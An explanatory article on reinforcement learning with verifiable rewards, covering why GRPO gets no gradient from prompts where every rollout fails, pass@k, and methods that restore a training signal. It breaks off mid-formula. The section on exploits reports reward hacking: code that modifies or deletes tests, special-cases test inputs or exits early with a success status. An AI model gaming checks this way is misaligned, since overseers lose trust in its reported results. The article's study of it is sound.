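# Prompts on which every attempt fails: why group-relative reinforcement learning gets no gradient from them, and where new successes come from

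## Reinforcement learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Laboratories use the method mainly to improve models at mathematics and programming. The most common algorithms score each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem, so a problem on which every attempt fails provides no training signal. Yet models later solve some problems on which all their early attempts failed.

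### Prompts, rollouts and verifiers

A language model continues a piece of text, the prompt, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same algebra problem can end in different answers. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, written π(y | x). Its shape is determined by the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The quantity that matters for training is p, the total probability of all the responses that would pass as successes. If p is 0.005, the model succeeds about once in two hundred attempts.

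The base model is the model as it was before the reinforcement learning run. The term often suggests a model that has only been pretrained on raw text, but here it also includes models that have since been fine-tuned. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started their mathematics runs from pretrained models and their coding runs from models already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

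A rollout is one response that the current model samples for a prompt during training. The verifier determines whether the rollout earns reward. For a mathematics problem, the verifier can be a few lines of code that extract the final answer from a marked box and compare it with the known solution. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It replaced the reward model used in earlier practice, a second neural network that scores responses, with a checking function.

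In the simplest case, the reward r(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it does not. The verifier gives no other feedback, so a solution with an error only in its last line of arithmetic gets the same 0 as a page of gibberish.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training tries to raise the expected reward J, the average of r over the training prompts and over the responses that the model gives to them. Ordinary neural network training would differentiate the reward with respect to the parameters, but a test suite has no useful derivative. The parameters affect the reward only by changing which responses are likely. For a single prompt, J is the sum over all responses of π(y | x) times r(x, y), so its gradient is the sum of r(x, y) times ∇π(y | x). Since ∇π equals π times ∇ log π, this becomes an average over the model's own responses:

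∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

This is the policy gradient ("policy" means whatever chooses the actions, here the language model). We can estimate it by sampling a response, finding the direction in parameter space that would make that response more probable, and multiplying that direction by the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, derives the formula this way and presents REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm that steps along the estimate. The estimate uses only responses the model produced, so a correct solution that is never sampled has no effect on it, however close the model may have been to writing it.

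The estimate is right on average but noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the particular response:

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Subtracting b(x) does not change the average gradient estimate. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The subtracted term is b(x) times ∇ log π, so it also averages to zero.

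A toy case shows how a baseline can reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a model can give only two responses, one right and one wrong, each with probability one half, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right one. The true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, a sampled right answer gives an estimate of 0.5 and a wrong one gives 0, so neither estimate equals the true gradient. A baseline of 0.5 removes the noise here, because a right answer then gives 0.5 × 0.5 and a wrong one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5), which both equal 0.25.

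A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. It sets how strongly training raises the rollout's probability, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. The usual baseline is the expected reward on the prompt, called the value, which equals p for 0/1 rewards. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this choice is a heuristic. The baseline that minimizes noise also depends on the size of the gradients, and finding it takes a lot of computation. With the value as baseline, rare successes have larger advantages than routine ones. A success has an advantage of 0.9 on a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, but only 0.1 on a prompt that it solves nine times in ten.

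### Where GRPO came from

The exact value of p is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm previously used for most reinforcement learning of language models, does this with a second network, the value network, which learns during the run to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described two drawbacks of this approach. The value network is typically about as large as the model itself, so storing and training it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train the network to predict accurately at every token, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token of a response.

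*DeepSeekMath* therefore dropped the value network. Its replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of G rollouts for each prompt and uses the mean reward of the group as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Take a group of eight rollouts with two successes. The mean is 0.25, so each success stands 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The full objective also limits how far an update can profit from changing a token's probability, and it includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, an earlier copy of the model under training.

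Zeng and colleagues cite work showing that dividing by the standard deviation biases the objective without improving results, and many implementations now leave this step out. Some later variants also compute each rollout's baseline from the remaining G − 1 rollouts. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that including a rollout's own reward in its baseline cancels part of that reward, which shrinks the expected gradient to (G − 1)/G of its true size. For a group of 16, the only effect is that the gradient step is about 6% shorter.

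*DeepSeekMath* still scored responses with learned reward models. It trained a model of 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question, and accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO became widespread a year later with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which combined it with rule-based checks of mathematical answers and code. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit their mistakes. One of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gong and colleagues (November 2026) describe GRPO and its many variants as the staple of training for reasoning models, with extensions to agents.

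The smaller the group, the less likely it is to contain a rare success. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, and Zeng and colleagues report that even industrial runs often use 16 or fewer, because generating long responses takes a lot of compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger group also means fewer prompts per step. The DeepSeek run lasted 10,400 steps but covered its data only 1.6 times, so a typical question came up once or twice and received only 16 or 32 rollouts in all of training.

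### Measuring what a model can solve: pass@k

A model's average score says little about problems it solves only occasionally. For those, researchers use pass@k, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of k independent samples. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard. The paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, and tested it on 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem. With a hundred samples per problem, at least one sample passed on 70.2% of them.

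Since p is unknown, pass@k too needs an estimate. The obvious procedure is to draw n samples, count the c successes, and put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. (It comes out too low on average, because the formula curves downward in p.) They use instead

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain only failures. Each such selection is itself a fair draw of k samples from the model, which is why averaging over all of them gives an unbiased answer.

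Suppose one of four samples succeeds, and we want to estimate pass@2. There are C(4, 2) = 6 ways to choose two of the four samples, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them don't include the success, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Using the observed failure rate of 3/4 directly would give 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100.

In training, when k equals the group size G, pass@k for the current model is the probability that a group contains at least one success. Chen and colleagues show three example problems that a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A group of 16 rollouts would almost surely contain a success on the first problem, and would contain one about 95% of the time on the second and about 8% of the time on the third. If the third problem came up twice in training, all 32 rollouts would most likely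 fail.

Pass@k also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the sampler's choices are. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100.

### Exploits and the ceiling check

The definition of pass@k uses "accepts" rather than "solves", and a verifier can accept and reward a response that does not solve the problem. Such a response is called an exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs that the tests leave out. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists more blatant exploits: deleting or modifying the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a status that signals success. The wider literature uses the term reward hacking for the resulting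 pattern, in which reward goes up while the intended task remains undone.

Mathematics has a milder form of the problem, the lucky guess, where faulty reasoning ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues checked by hand how much this inflated their results. They examined the 25 questions in GSM8K, a school arithmetic dataset, that the base model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one of the correct answers rested on valid reasoning.

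The policy gradient does not distinguish an exploit from a solution. Both have reward 1, so training raises the probability of both. Moya and colleagues prove a stronger result, that a complete log of a run, with every prompt, response and verifier decision, has the same statistical distribution whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong. This is because correctness affects the run only through the verifier's decisions. Finding exploits therefore takes outside information, such as a person reading the accepted responses or a further set of tests.

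A ceiling check is one way to decide which prompts to examine. It compares a model's reward on each training prompt with the base model's pass@k on the same prompt, and flags prompts where the reward is higher than expected from that pass@k.

The word "ceiling" reflects the view that this kind of training cannot take a model beyond what its base model can already solve. Yue and colleagues treated the base model as an upper bound, with its pass@256 as a practical stand-in. In their experiments, trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. They concluded that training made the model's existing successes more frequent without adding new ones. If that held without exception, reward on a prompt that the base model could not solve at all would be very suspicious.

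Models sometimes seem to start earning reward on prompts where every attempt had failed, and there are many such prompts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 attempts per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on a commonly used training set of mathematics problems. Fewer than half of the problems had even one correct attempt. When they trained the same model on a selection of hard problems, most of which it could not solve at the start, about 6% eventually yielded some reward. Under GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails produces an update of exactly zero for its prompt, so those failures cannot explain how the model later comes to earn reward there.

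## Why a group of failed attempts gives no reward gradient

When every rollout in a group fails, each one is exactly as good as the group's average, so the rewards favor none of them.

### Equal rewards, zero advantages

Suppose all G rollouts for a prompt x fail and each receives the same reward c. The value of c doesn't affect the result. It is 0 with a 0/1 verifier and −1 in *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The group mean is c, so the numerator of every advantage is c − c = 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, and 0/0 is undefined, so implementations need a rule for this case. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add a small constant to the denominator. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, sets the advantages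 to zero whenever all the rewards are equal. Both rules give A_i = 0 for every rollout.

The reward part of the update for this prompt is

g(x) = (1/G) Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

Every term in the sum has a factor of zero, so g(x) = 0 whatever the responses were.

The advantages are still zero without the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") omits that division and uses the advantage r_i − mean, which is again c − c. A leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts, is also c, so those advantages are zero too.

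Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a formula that covers mixed groups as well. If k of the G rollouts succeed, the GRPO update for the prompt is

g(x) = σ (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the successes, s₋ is the average over the failures, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The update moves the model towards its successes and away from its failures, scaled by σ, which is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when k is 0 or G. Dr. GRPO scales the update by σ² instead.

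The zero arises because the baseline comes from the group itself. PPO's value network might predict a reward of 0.05 for the same prompt, and each failure would then have an advantage of −0.05. Training would make those particular failures less probable, though it would still have no correct response to imitate. (Some of the methods that restore a signal to failed groups rely on an outside baseline of this kind.)

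The model can still change when the reward gradient is zero. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that the penalty for moving away from the reference model, if a run uses one, still acts on an all-failure group. The other prompts in the batch also change the parameters that produce the responses to x. The derivation shows only that the own-prompt term, the part of the change that comes from reward on x itself, is zero.

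### Zero in the sample, small on average

That result concerns the group the model actually produced. The expected gradient, the average over all the groups it might have produced, is zero only if success is impossible or if no small change in the parameters would make it more likely. Two results in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show how its size depends on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The expected gradient of the reward on a prompt is ∇p, and the average of ∇ log π over successful responses alone is ∇p divided by p. Therefore

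∇p = p × E[ ∇ log π(y | x) | success ]

If the model solves one prompt a tenth as often as another, and successes on both have gradients of similar size, the first prompt's expected gradient is about a tenth as large.

In training, this small average comes from many zeros and a few large values. Take again a toy model whose only parameter is the log-odds of the right answer, and let p be 0.01. The true gradient is p(1 − p), or 0.0099. Under Dr. GRPO, a group of 16 rollouts with no success gives 0, and a group with one success gives 15/256, or 0.059, about six times the true gradient. Kim and Barke (2026) derive the general rule in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, while studying rollouts generated with hints. If a response with probability q appears once in a batch of N samples, it contributes 1/(Nq) times its average contribution, which is 6.25 times for N = 16 and q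 = 0.01.

If the rollouts are independent draws, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.01 and G = 16 this is 0.99^16, or about 85%.

| Success probability p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94% |

For small p, the chance that a group contains a success is roughly G times p. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes GRPO as stalling when Gp is far below 1 on most prompts. Repeating a prompt gives it another chance to produce a success, but prompts are often repeated only a few times. In a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, where a typical question received 16 or 32 rollouts in total, a prompt with p = 0.01 would have a 72% chance of no successes even with 32 rollouts.

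The formula applies to a single prompt, so the share of all-failure groups in a dataset is the average of (1 − p)^G over its prompts, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *I-SDPO*. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead can give a very different number. Suppose G = 16, half the prompts in a dataset are impossible, and the other half have p = 0.6. The average success rate is 0.3, for which the formula gives 0.33%, but about half of the groups fail completely.

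### What the first success does

In a group of 16 attempts with one success, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √15/16, or 0.242. The success gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242 = 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.0625/0.242 = −0.26. Cai and colleagues give the general formulas for a group of G attempts with k successes, in which each success gets √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). With eight successes and eight failures, these are 1 and −1, so a lone success gets almost four times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group.

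| Advantage, G = 16 | All 16 fail | The one success | Each of the 15 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1.00 | −0.07 |

Implementations differ slightly. Koyluoglu uses the sample standard deviation, which has G − 1 in place of G, so the GRPO figures become 3.75 and −0.25.

The clipping rule in the objective limits how quickly training can build on a rare success. *DAPO* illustrates this with a token of probability 0.01. Under the usual limit of 20%, an update gains nothing by raising that probability above 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 28%.

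A single success can still be enough to start learning. When Qu and colleagues trained on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until the model happened to succeed once, and training then quickly reinforced that success. Bay and Yearick simulated the same mechanism with 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, so nothing learned on one prompt could carry over to another. They took the starting success rates from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had attempted 64 times each. After 150 steps of GRPO with groups of 8, the initially hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99. The same quarter reached 0.88 under Dr. GRPO, which gives rare successes less weight.

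So reinforcing sampled successes can greatly raise success rates on hard prompts without any transfer from other prompts. But the simulation gave every prompt 1,200 rollouts, many times what a typical prompt gets in a real run, and most prompts in the hardest quarter were not close to impossible. Only 4.0% of the Big-Math problems had no success in 64 attempts.

### How common all-failure groups are

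The published share of prompts on which every attempt fails varies widely, mostly because the datasets and models differ. Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, attempt each of the 37,970 competition-style problems in DeepScaleR eight times. It failed every attempt on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 17.1%. Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of prompts with zero reward before and after one pass of GRPO over the data. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 45.6% to 39.9% on MATH and from 82.9% to 78.2% on DAPO-MATH, the harder set of problems that came with the DAPO system. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 41.7% to 39.3% on MATH and from 79.2% to 77.5% on DAPO-MATH. The larger model started with a smaller share on both datasets, but training reduced it less. After training, both models still got no reward on more than three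 quarters of the DAPO-MATH prompts.

Many papers count all-failure groups together with all-success groups, which have zero advantages for the same reason. In Koyluoglu's training runs, the combined share was 62% with 4 rollouts per prompt, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of the group size doubled the compute needed for generation but cut the combined share by only about a fifth. Most of the prompts that produce these groups have success rates so close to 0 or 1 that extra rollouts seldom yield both successes and failures. Using the Big-Math solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate a combined share of 44% with 8 rollouts, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64.

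At the extreme, every group in a run fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a first attempt on a task far beyond the base model, where the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested Dr. GRPO and three other methods on a task that the base model never solved. None of them ever received a reward, even though two ran for about five times as long as the others. All four methods learned a version of the task on which the base model began with a success rate of about 20%. The runs that never received a reward had no easier problems from which learning could carry over.

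It is less clear whether all-failure groups also make the final model worse. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, more than 35% of the prompts had no correct rollout. It also compared a plain GRPO run with a stronger variant at a series of checkpoints, and the share of all-failure prompts correlated with lower relative test scores (r = −0.86). This is weak evidence that the failed groups caused the lower scores, because a better model fails on fewer prompts whatever made it better, and successive checkpoints of the same two runs are not independent.

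Koyluoglu's experiments come closer to a test because they change how many uninformative groups a run contains. The method predicts before generation which prompts will give mixed results, and chooses those. Across ten combinations of prompts per step and rollouts per prompt, the share of uninformative groups it removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy (r ≈ 0.00). In one setup it removed 95.5% of them and accuracy rose 0.9 points, while in another it removed 56.5% and accuracy rose 2.1 points. With only ten setups, the 95% interval for the correlation is −0.63 to +0.63, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. The uninformative groups also include those where every attempt succeeded. All-failure groups clearly waste computation, but the evidence that removing them is what improves a model is much weaker.

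### Why DAPO discards them

DAPO handles these groups with dynamic sampling. It generates 16 rollouts for each prompt, drops every prompt on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed, and keeps generating until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed results. *DAPO* justifies this mainly by the all-success groups, which become more common as the model improves. If half the prompts in a batch of 512 contribute nothing, the gradient is an average over 512 terms of which only 256 are nonzero, so it is smaller than it should be and noisier. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful prompts constant. In DAPO's ablation, which added its techniques one after another, dynamic sampling came last and raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

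Dropping groups means generating more rollouts. In Koyluoglu's comparison, DAPO dropped half of its groups and generated 137 rollouts per step to get 64 useful ones. It reached 42.5% accuracy on held-out problems, against 40.2% for plain sampling with 64 rollouts per step. Part of that difference is due to the extra rollouts, since plain sampling with 128 per step reached up to 41.6%.

Dynamic sampling does not help the model learn from prompts it cannot solve. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, it discards most hard prompts and so tilts training towards problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) examines the hard prompts that remain and finds that filtering barely changes the average advantage of correct responses, since these are nearly always in mixed groups anyway. The average for incorrect responses becomes much more negative, because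 the filter removes all the failures whose advantage was zero. The paper concludes that the filter teaches the model more to avoid the failures it has seen than to repeat its rare successes. Within each group, however, the advantages still add up to zero, so the asymmetry appears only in averages over responses.

A discarded group is left out of the whole objective, so its rollouts cannot affect the model, even through terms that don't depend on reward. They therefore cannot make a first success more likely.

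### The argument from the missing gradient

Suppose now that a model starts to earn reward on a prompt where the base model had no success. The argument that this needs a special explanation has three premises:

1. As long as every rollout on a prompt fails, reward on that prompt adds nothing to the updates.
2. The base model's probability of success on the prompt is negligible.
3. The model's behavior on the prompt changes only when training updates its parameters.

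It follows that reward on the prompt did not produce the first success, so something else did.

The claim about the gradient is the firmest of the three because it is arithmetic. But it holds only when all the failures receive equal rewards, and some reward schemes don't guarantee that. DAPO's system subtracts up to 1 point from responses that run too long, so two wrong answers of different lengths can have different rewards. Without the filter, the shorter one would get a positive advantage, and the failed prompt would produce a reward gradient that favors short failures, not correct answers.

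The claim that behavior changes only through updates holds if everything else about the attempt stays the same. If engineers raise the length limit or correct a faulty reference answer during a run, successes can appear without any learning. Qu and colleagues found that a low length limit makes some problems look harder than they are, because it cuts off solutions before they reach an answer.

A success probability can be negligible for one prompt and still matter across a dataset. If 10,000 prompts each have p = 0.001 and each gets one group of 16 rollouts, a given prompt has only a 1.6% chance of yielding a success, but about 160 of the 10,000 will yield one. Each of those successes looks surprising if one examines its prompt alone, but an untrained model would have produced just as many.

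The conclusion also applies only to the first success. After that, the prompt has a strong reward gradient of its own, so a prompt that ends the run with a high success rate may have needed outside help or luck only once.

### Two questions about a first success

What made the first successful response likely is a separate question from whether it really solved the problem. Two possible causes are cross-prompt generalization, where reward on other prompts changed the model's behavior on this one, and drift, where the change came from parts of training that do not depend on which rollouts were right. An exploit is not a third alternative, because it needs a cause as much as a real solution does. For example, a model that hard-codes the expected outputs of a test suite may have learned to do so on other programming problems, in which case the first success is both an exploit and a case of generalization.

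The list also leaves out luck, which Koyluoglu's data suggest is common. Koyluoglu tested models on 500 held-out problems, with 16 attempts per problem before and after training. On average, about 36 problems went from no successes to at least one. The models never trained on these problems, so reward on them cannot have been the cause. But about 26 problems went from at least one success to none, and two runs that were identical except for their random seed differed on about 32 of the newly solved problems. Koyluoglu concludes that most of the changes came from sampling, not training.

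Separating the two questions and adding luck gives a grid with six cells. The entries are illustrations.

| What made the response likely | Valid solution | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Luck: its probability was still about the same as in the base model | A correct derivation that the base model writes once in 2,000 attempts | A wrong derivation that happens to end in the right number |
| Cross-prompt generalization: reward on other prompts raised its probability | A technique that training strengthened on easier problems | Hard-coded test outputs, after the same trick earned reward on other problems |
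| Drift: a part of training that ignores correctness raised its probability | A correct solution that used to hit the length limit, after responses became shorter | A bare guess that turns out right, after the model began to skip its reasoning |

The rows differ by degree. Every first success involves a random draw, so "luck" here means that training had not noticeably changed the odds. Suppose training on other prompts has raised p from 0.0001 to 0.002, and a group of 16 then contains a success. The chance of this was still only about 3%, but it would have been about 0.16% without the other prompts. The columns are more clearly separated, since a response either solves the problem or does not, but a lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87 in all six cells. A lucky exploit can therefore become the model's usual answer to the prompt, just as a lucky solution can.

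## Training methods that take a signal from failed groups

The gradient is zero because GRPO compares each rollout with the mean of its own group and the verifier gives every failure the same reward. Many training methods change one or the other, so the rewards from a prompt that the model never solves can still change the model. Methods that only choose prompts don't do this. As Koyluoglu notes, they can only move generation to prompts where a gradient already exists.

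*What Broke & Why* advises logging the share of groups whose rewards are all equal from the first step, because the usual training curves can look fine after learning has stopped. One of its remedies is a reward with a range of values.

### Partial credit

Suppose the reward for a program is the fraction of tests it passes, and four rollouts pass 0, 2, 2 and 4 of ten tests. The mean reward is 0.2, so under Dr. GRPO the advantages are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. None of the programs passes all ten tests, but training makes the last one more probable.

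Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on problems that their base model could not solve. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small new programming language, so the model could not have seen solutions in that form. In one family of puzzles, HAS, the program must accept a tape if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 samples each.

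They then trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles in three ways. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO made no progress. With the fraction of tests passed as the reward, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. The third run started with the fraction reward and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

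The warm-up only had to make the model succeed occasionally, so that the all-or-nothing reward had something to reinforce. Each step generated 768 rollouts (16 for each of 48 prompts), so a success rate of one in 10,000 would yield a full pass about once every 13 steps. If the run sampled puzzles evenly, each came up about 29 times during the 450 steps. A success on one puzzle may also have helped with others, since similar programs can detect different patterns. The experiment does not separate these effects, but it shows that reward on failed attempts can get a model from failing in every group to succeeding in some.

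Sun and colleagues also tried to make the sudden rise happen earlier. One variant stored successful programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The rise came earlier, but the model then converged more slowly. Adding the verifier's feedback in the middle of a rollout also sped up training but made it less stable. Training on a related puzzle family could replace the warm-up, though another family of similar difficulty did not work.

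Partial credit does not always help. On a harder family, PREPEND, the graded reward rose a little and leveled off, and no program passed every test. The method depends on programs that pass more tests being closer to a solution, but a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is the right answer, without checking for the pattern. *CoRPO* (2025) raises the general objection that a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group average, which is low when most attempts fail.

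Partial credit can raise a model's scores while leaving most problems unsolved. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 7 billion parameters to write Q, a terse programming language used in finance, with a reward for each test passed and a bonus for passing all of them. GRPO raised the share of valid Q code from 3.1% to 89.1% and the average share of tests passed from 0.3% to 27.3%. But the model had mostly learned the syntax, and it fully solved only 5.0% of the test problems.

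A small reward for formatting can create a difference in reward within a failed group, as DAPO's length penalty can. In their other tasks, Agashe and colleagues gave a reward of 0.2 for correct formatting and 1 for the right answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, training therefore favors any that are well formatted.

### Hints and partial solutions

A second approach makes the problem easier for some of the rollouts. In POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), Qu and colleagues give the model the opening of a written solution. They collected problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on an equal mix of original and guided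 prompts. The model learned only from its own continuations, not from the opening.

A problem with a hint is a different prompt. An all-failure group on the original prompt still gives zero gradient, so any improvement there has to carry over from training with hints. Qu and colleagues attribute this transfer to overlap between attempts with and without hints. When reasoning models continue from a hint, they often go back and rework earlier steps, so they also practice from positions that an attempt without the hint could reach. To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. The model then solved more of the problems with hints, but its pass@32 on the original problems was lower, as the explanation predicts.

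The results on the hard problems, without hints at test time, were as follows.

| Training on the hard problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitating the full written solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The base model's pass@16 is above zero, presumably because fresh samples included successes that the first 128 had missed. Plain GRPO produced most of the improvement, and the hints added about 10 points of pass@16. Imitating the written solutions worked badly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. They also expect hints to fail on problems that require knowledge the model lacks.

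Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) object in *Off-Context GRPO* that this kind of training optimizes success with a hint, which the model won't have later. They correct for this by multiplying the update from each guided rollout by the ratio of the rollout's probability without the hint to its probability with it. If the model succeeds with probability p without the hint and q with it, the multiplier averages p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures. For p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, these are 0.025 and 1.65, so a success that depended on the hint contributes very little to the update.

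With exact ratios, the corrected update is on average the same as the update without hints. The average gradient therefore still shrinks with p, however good the hint is. Instead of a rare success at full weight, the model gets frequent successes at a small weight, which can make the estimate steadier but adds no signal on average. (The actual method clips the ratios, so it only approximates this.)

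They tested the method on 595 problems from the MATH benchmark that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed on all 64 attempts. The model trained with plain GRPO solved 1.0% of these problems in one attempt, compared with 6.2% for the corrected method and 6.8% for their own implementation of POPE. The average score on three other benchmarks was 27.8% for GRPO, 30.3% for POPE and 31.7% for the corrected method.

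With a model of 3 billion parameters, the corrected method solved 1.3% of the training problems and POPE solved 6.1%, although the corrected method again had the better benchmark average. The low solve rate fits the formula, since successes that depend on hints get almost no credit when p is tiny. The 3-billion-parameter results come from a single run, though, and the formula does not explain why the larger model did so much better.

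Worked examples of other problems can also serve as hints. In the Q experiment, Agashe and colleagues began by putting two solved examples in front of half the prompts and reduced that share to zero by the end of the run. The trained model solved 26.3% of the test problems without examples, compared with 5.0% after plain GRPO. The method is not reliable, though. When they combined it with a leave-one-out baseline, results improved on three of five reasoning tasks and got worse on the other two.

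Some methods supply a complete solution, so the model doesn't have to succeed first. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) starts with a stronger teacher model scoring the student's attempts. On prompts where every attempt failed, these scores mostly made the attempts less likely and gave no guidance toward a correct solution. The paper therefore adds correct solutions written by the teacher and trains the student to imitate them, which is equivalent to giving each token of those solutions an advantage of 1. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a related method, RE-GRPO, in which a language model repairs failed attempts and the model being trained learns from the repaired versions.

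### Penalties for failure

Failed groups can also provide a gradient without any information about correct answers if the baseline is the mean reward over the whole batch instead of the group. If 30% of all rollouts in the batch succeed, every rollout in an all-failure group has an advantage of −0.3, and training makes all of them less probable. Any constant baseline above the failing reward also gives failures a negative advantage. With 0/1 rewards and a baseline of zero, failures still contribute no gradient.

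Some methods set the advantages directly. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, discuss one called PSR-NSR, which gives every failure −1 and every success 0.1. They found that training with such fixed penalties can easily collapse, with a sharp drop in the number of questions the model fully solves. Their own method, NGRPO, keeps the group normalization but adds one imaginary rollout with the maximum reward when it computes the mean and standard deviation. In a group of G failures, the mean becomes 1/(G + 1) and the standard deviation √G/(G + 1), so every failure gets

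A = −1/√G

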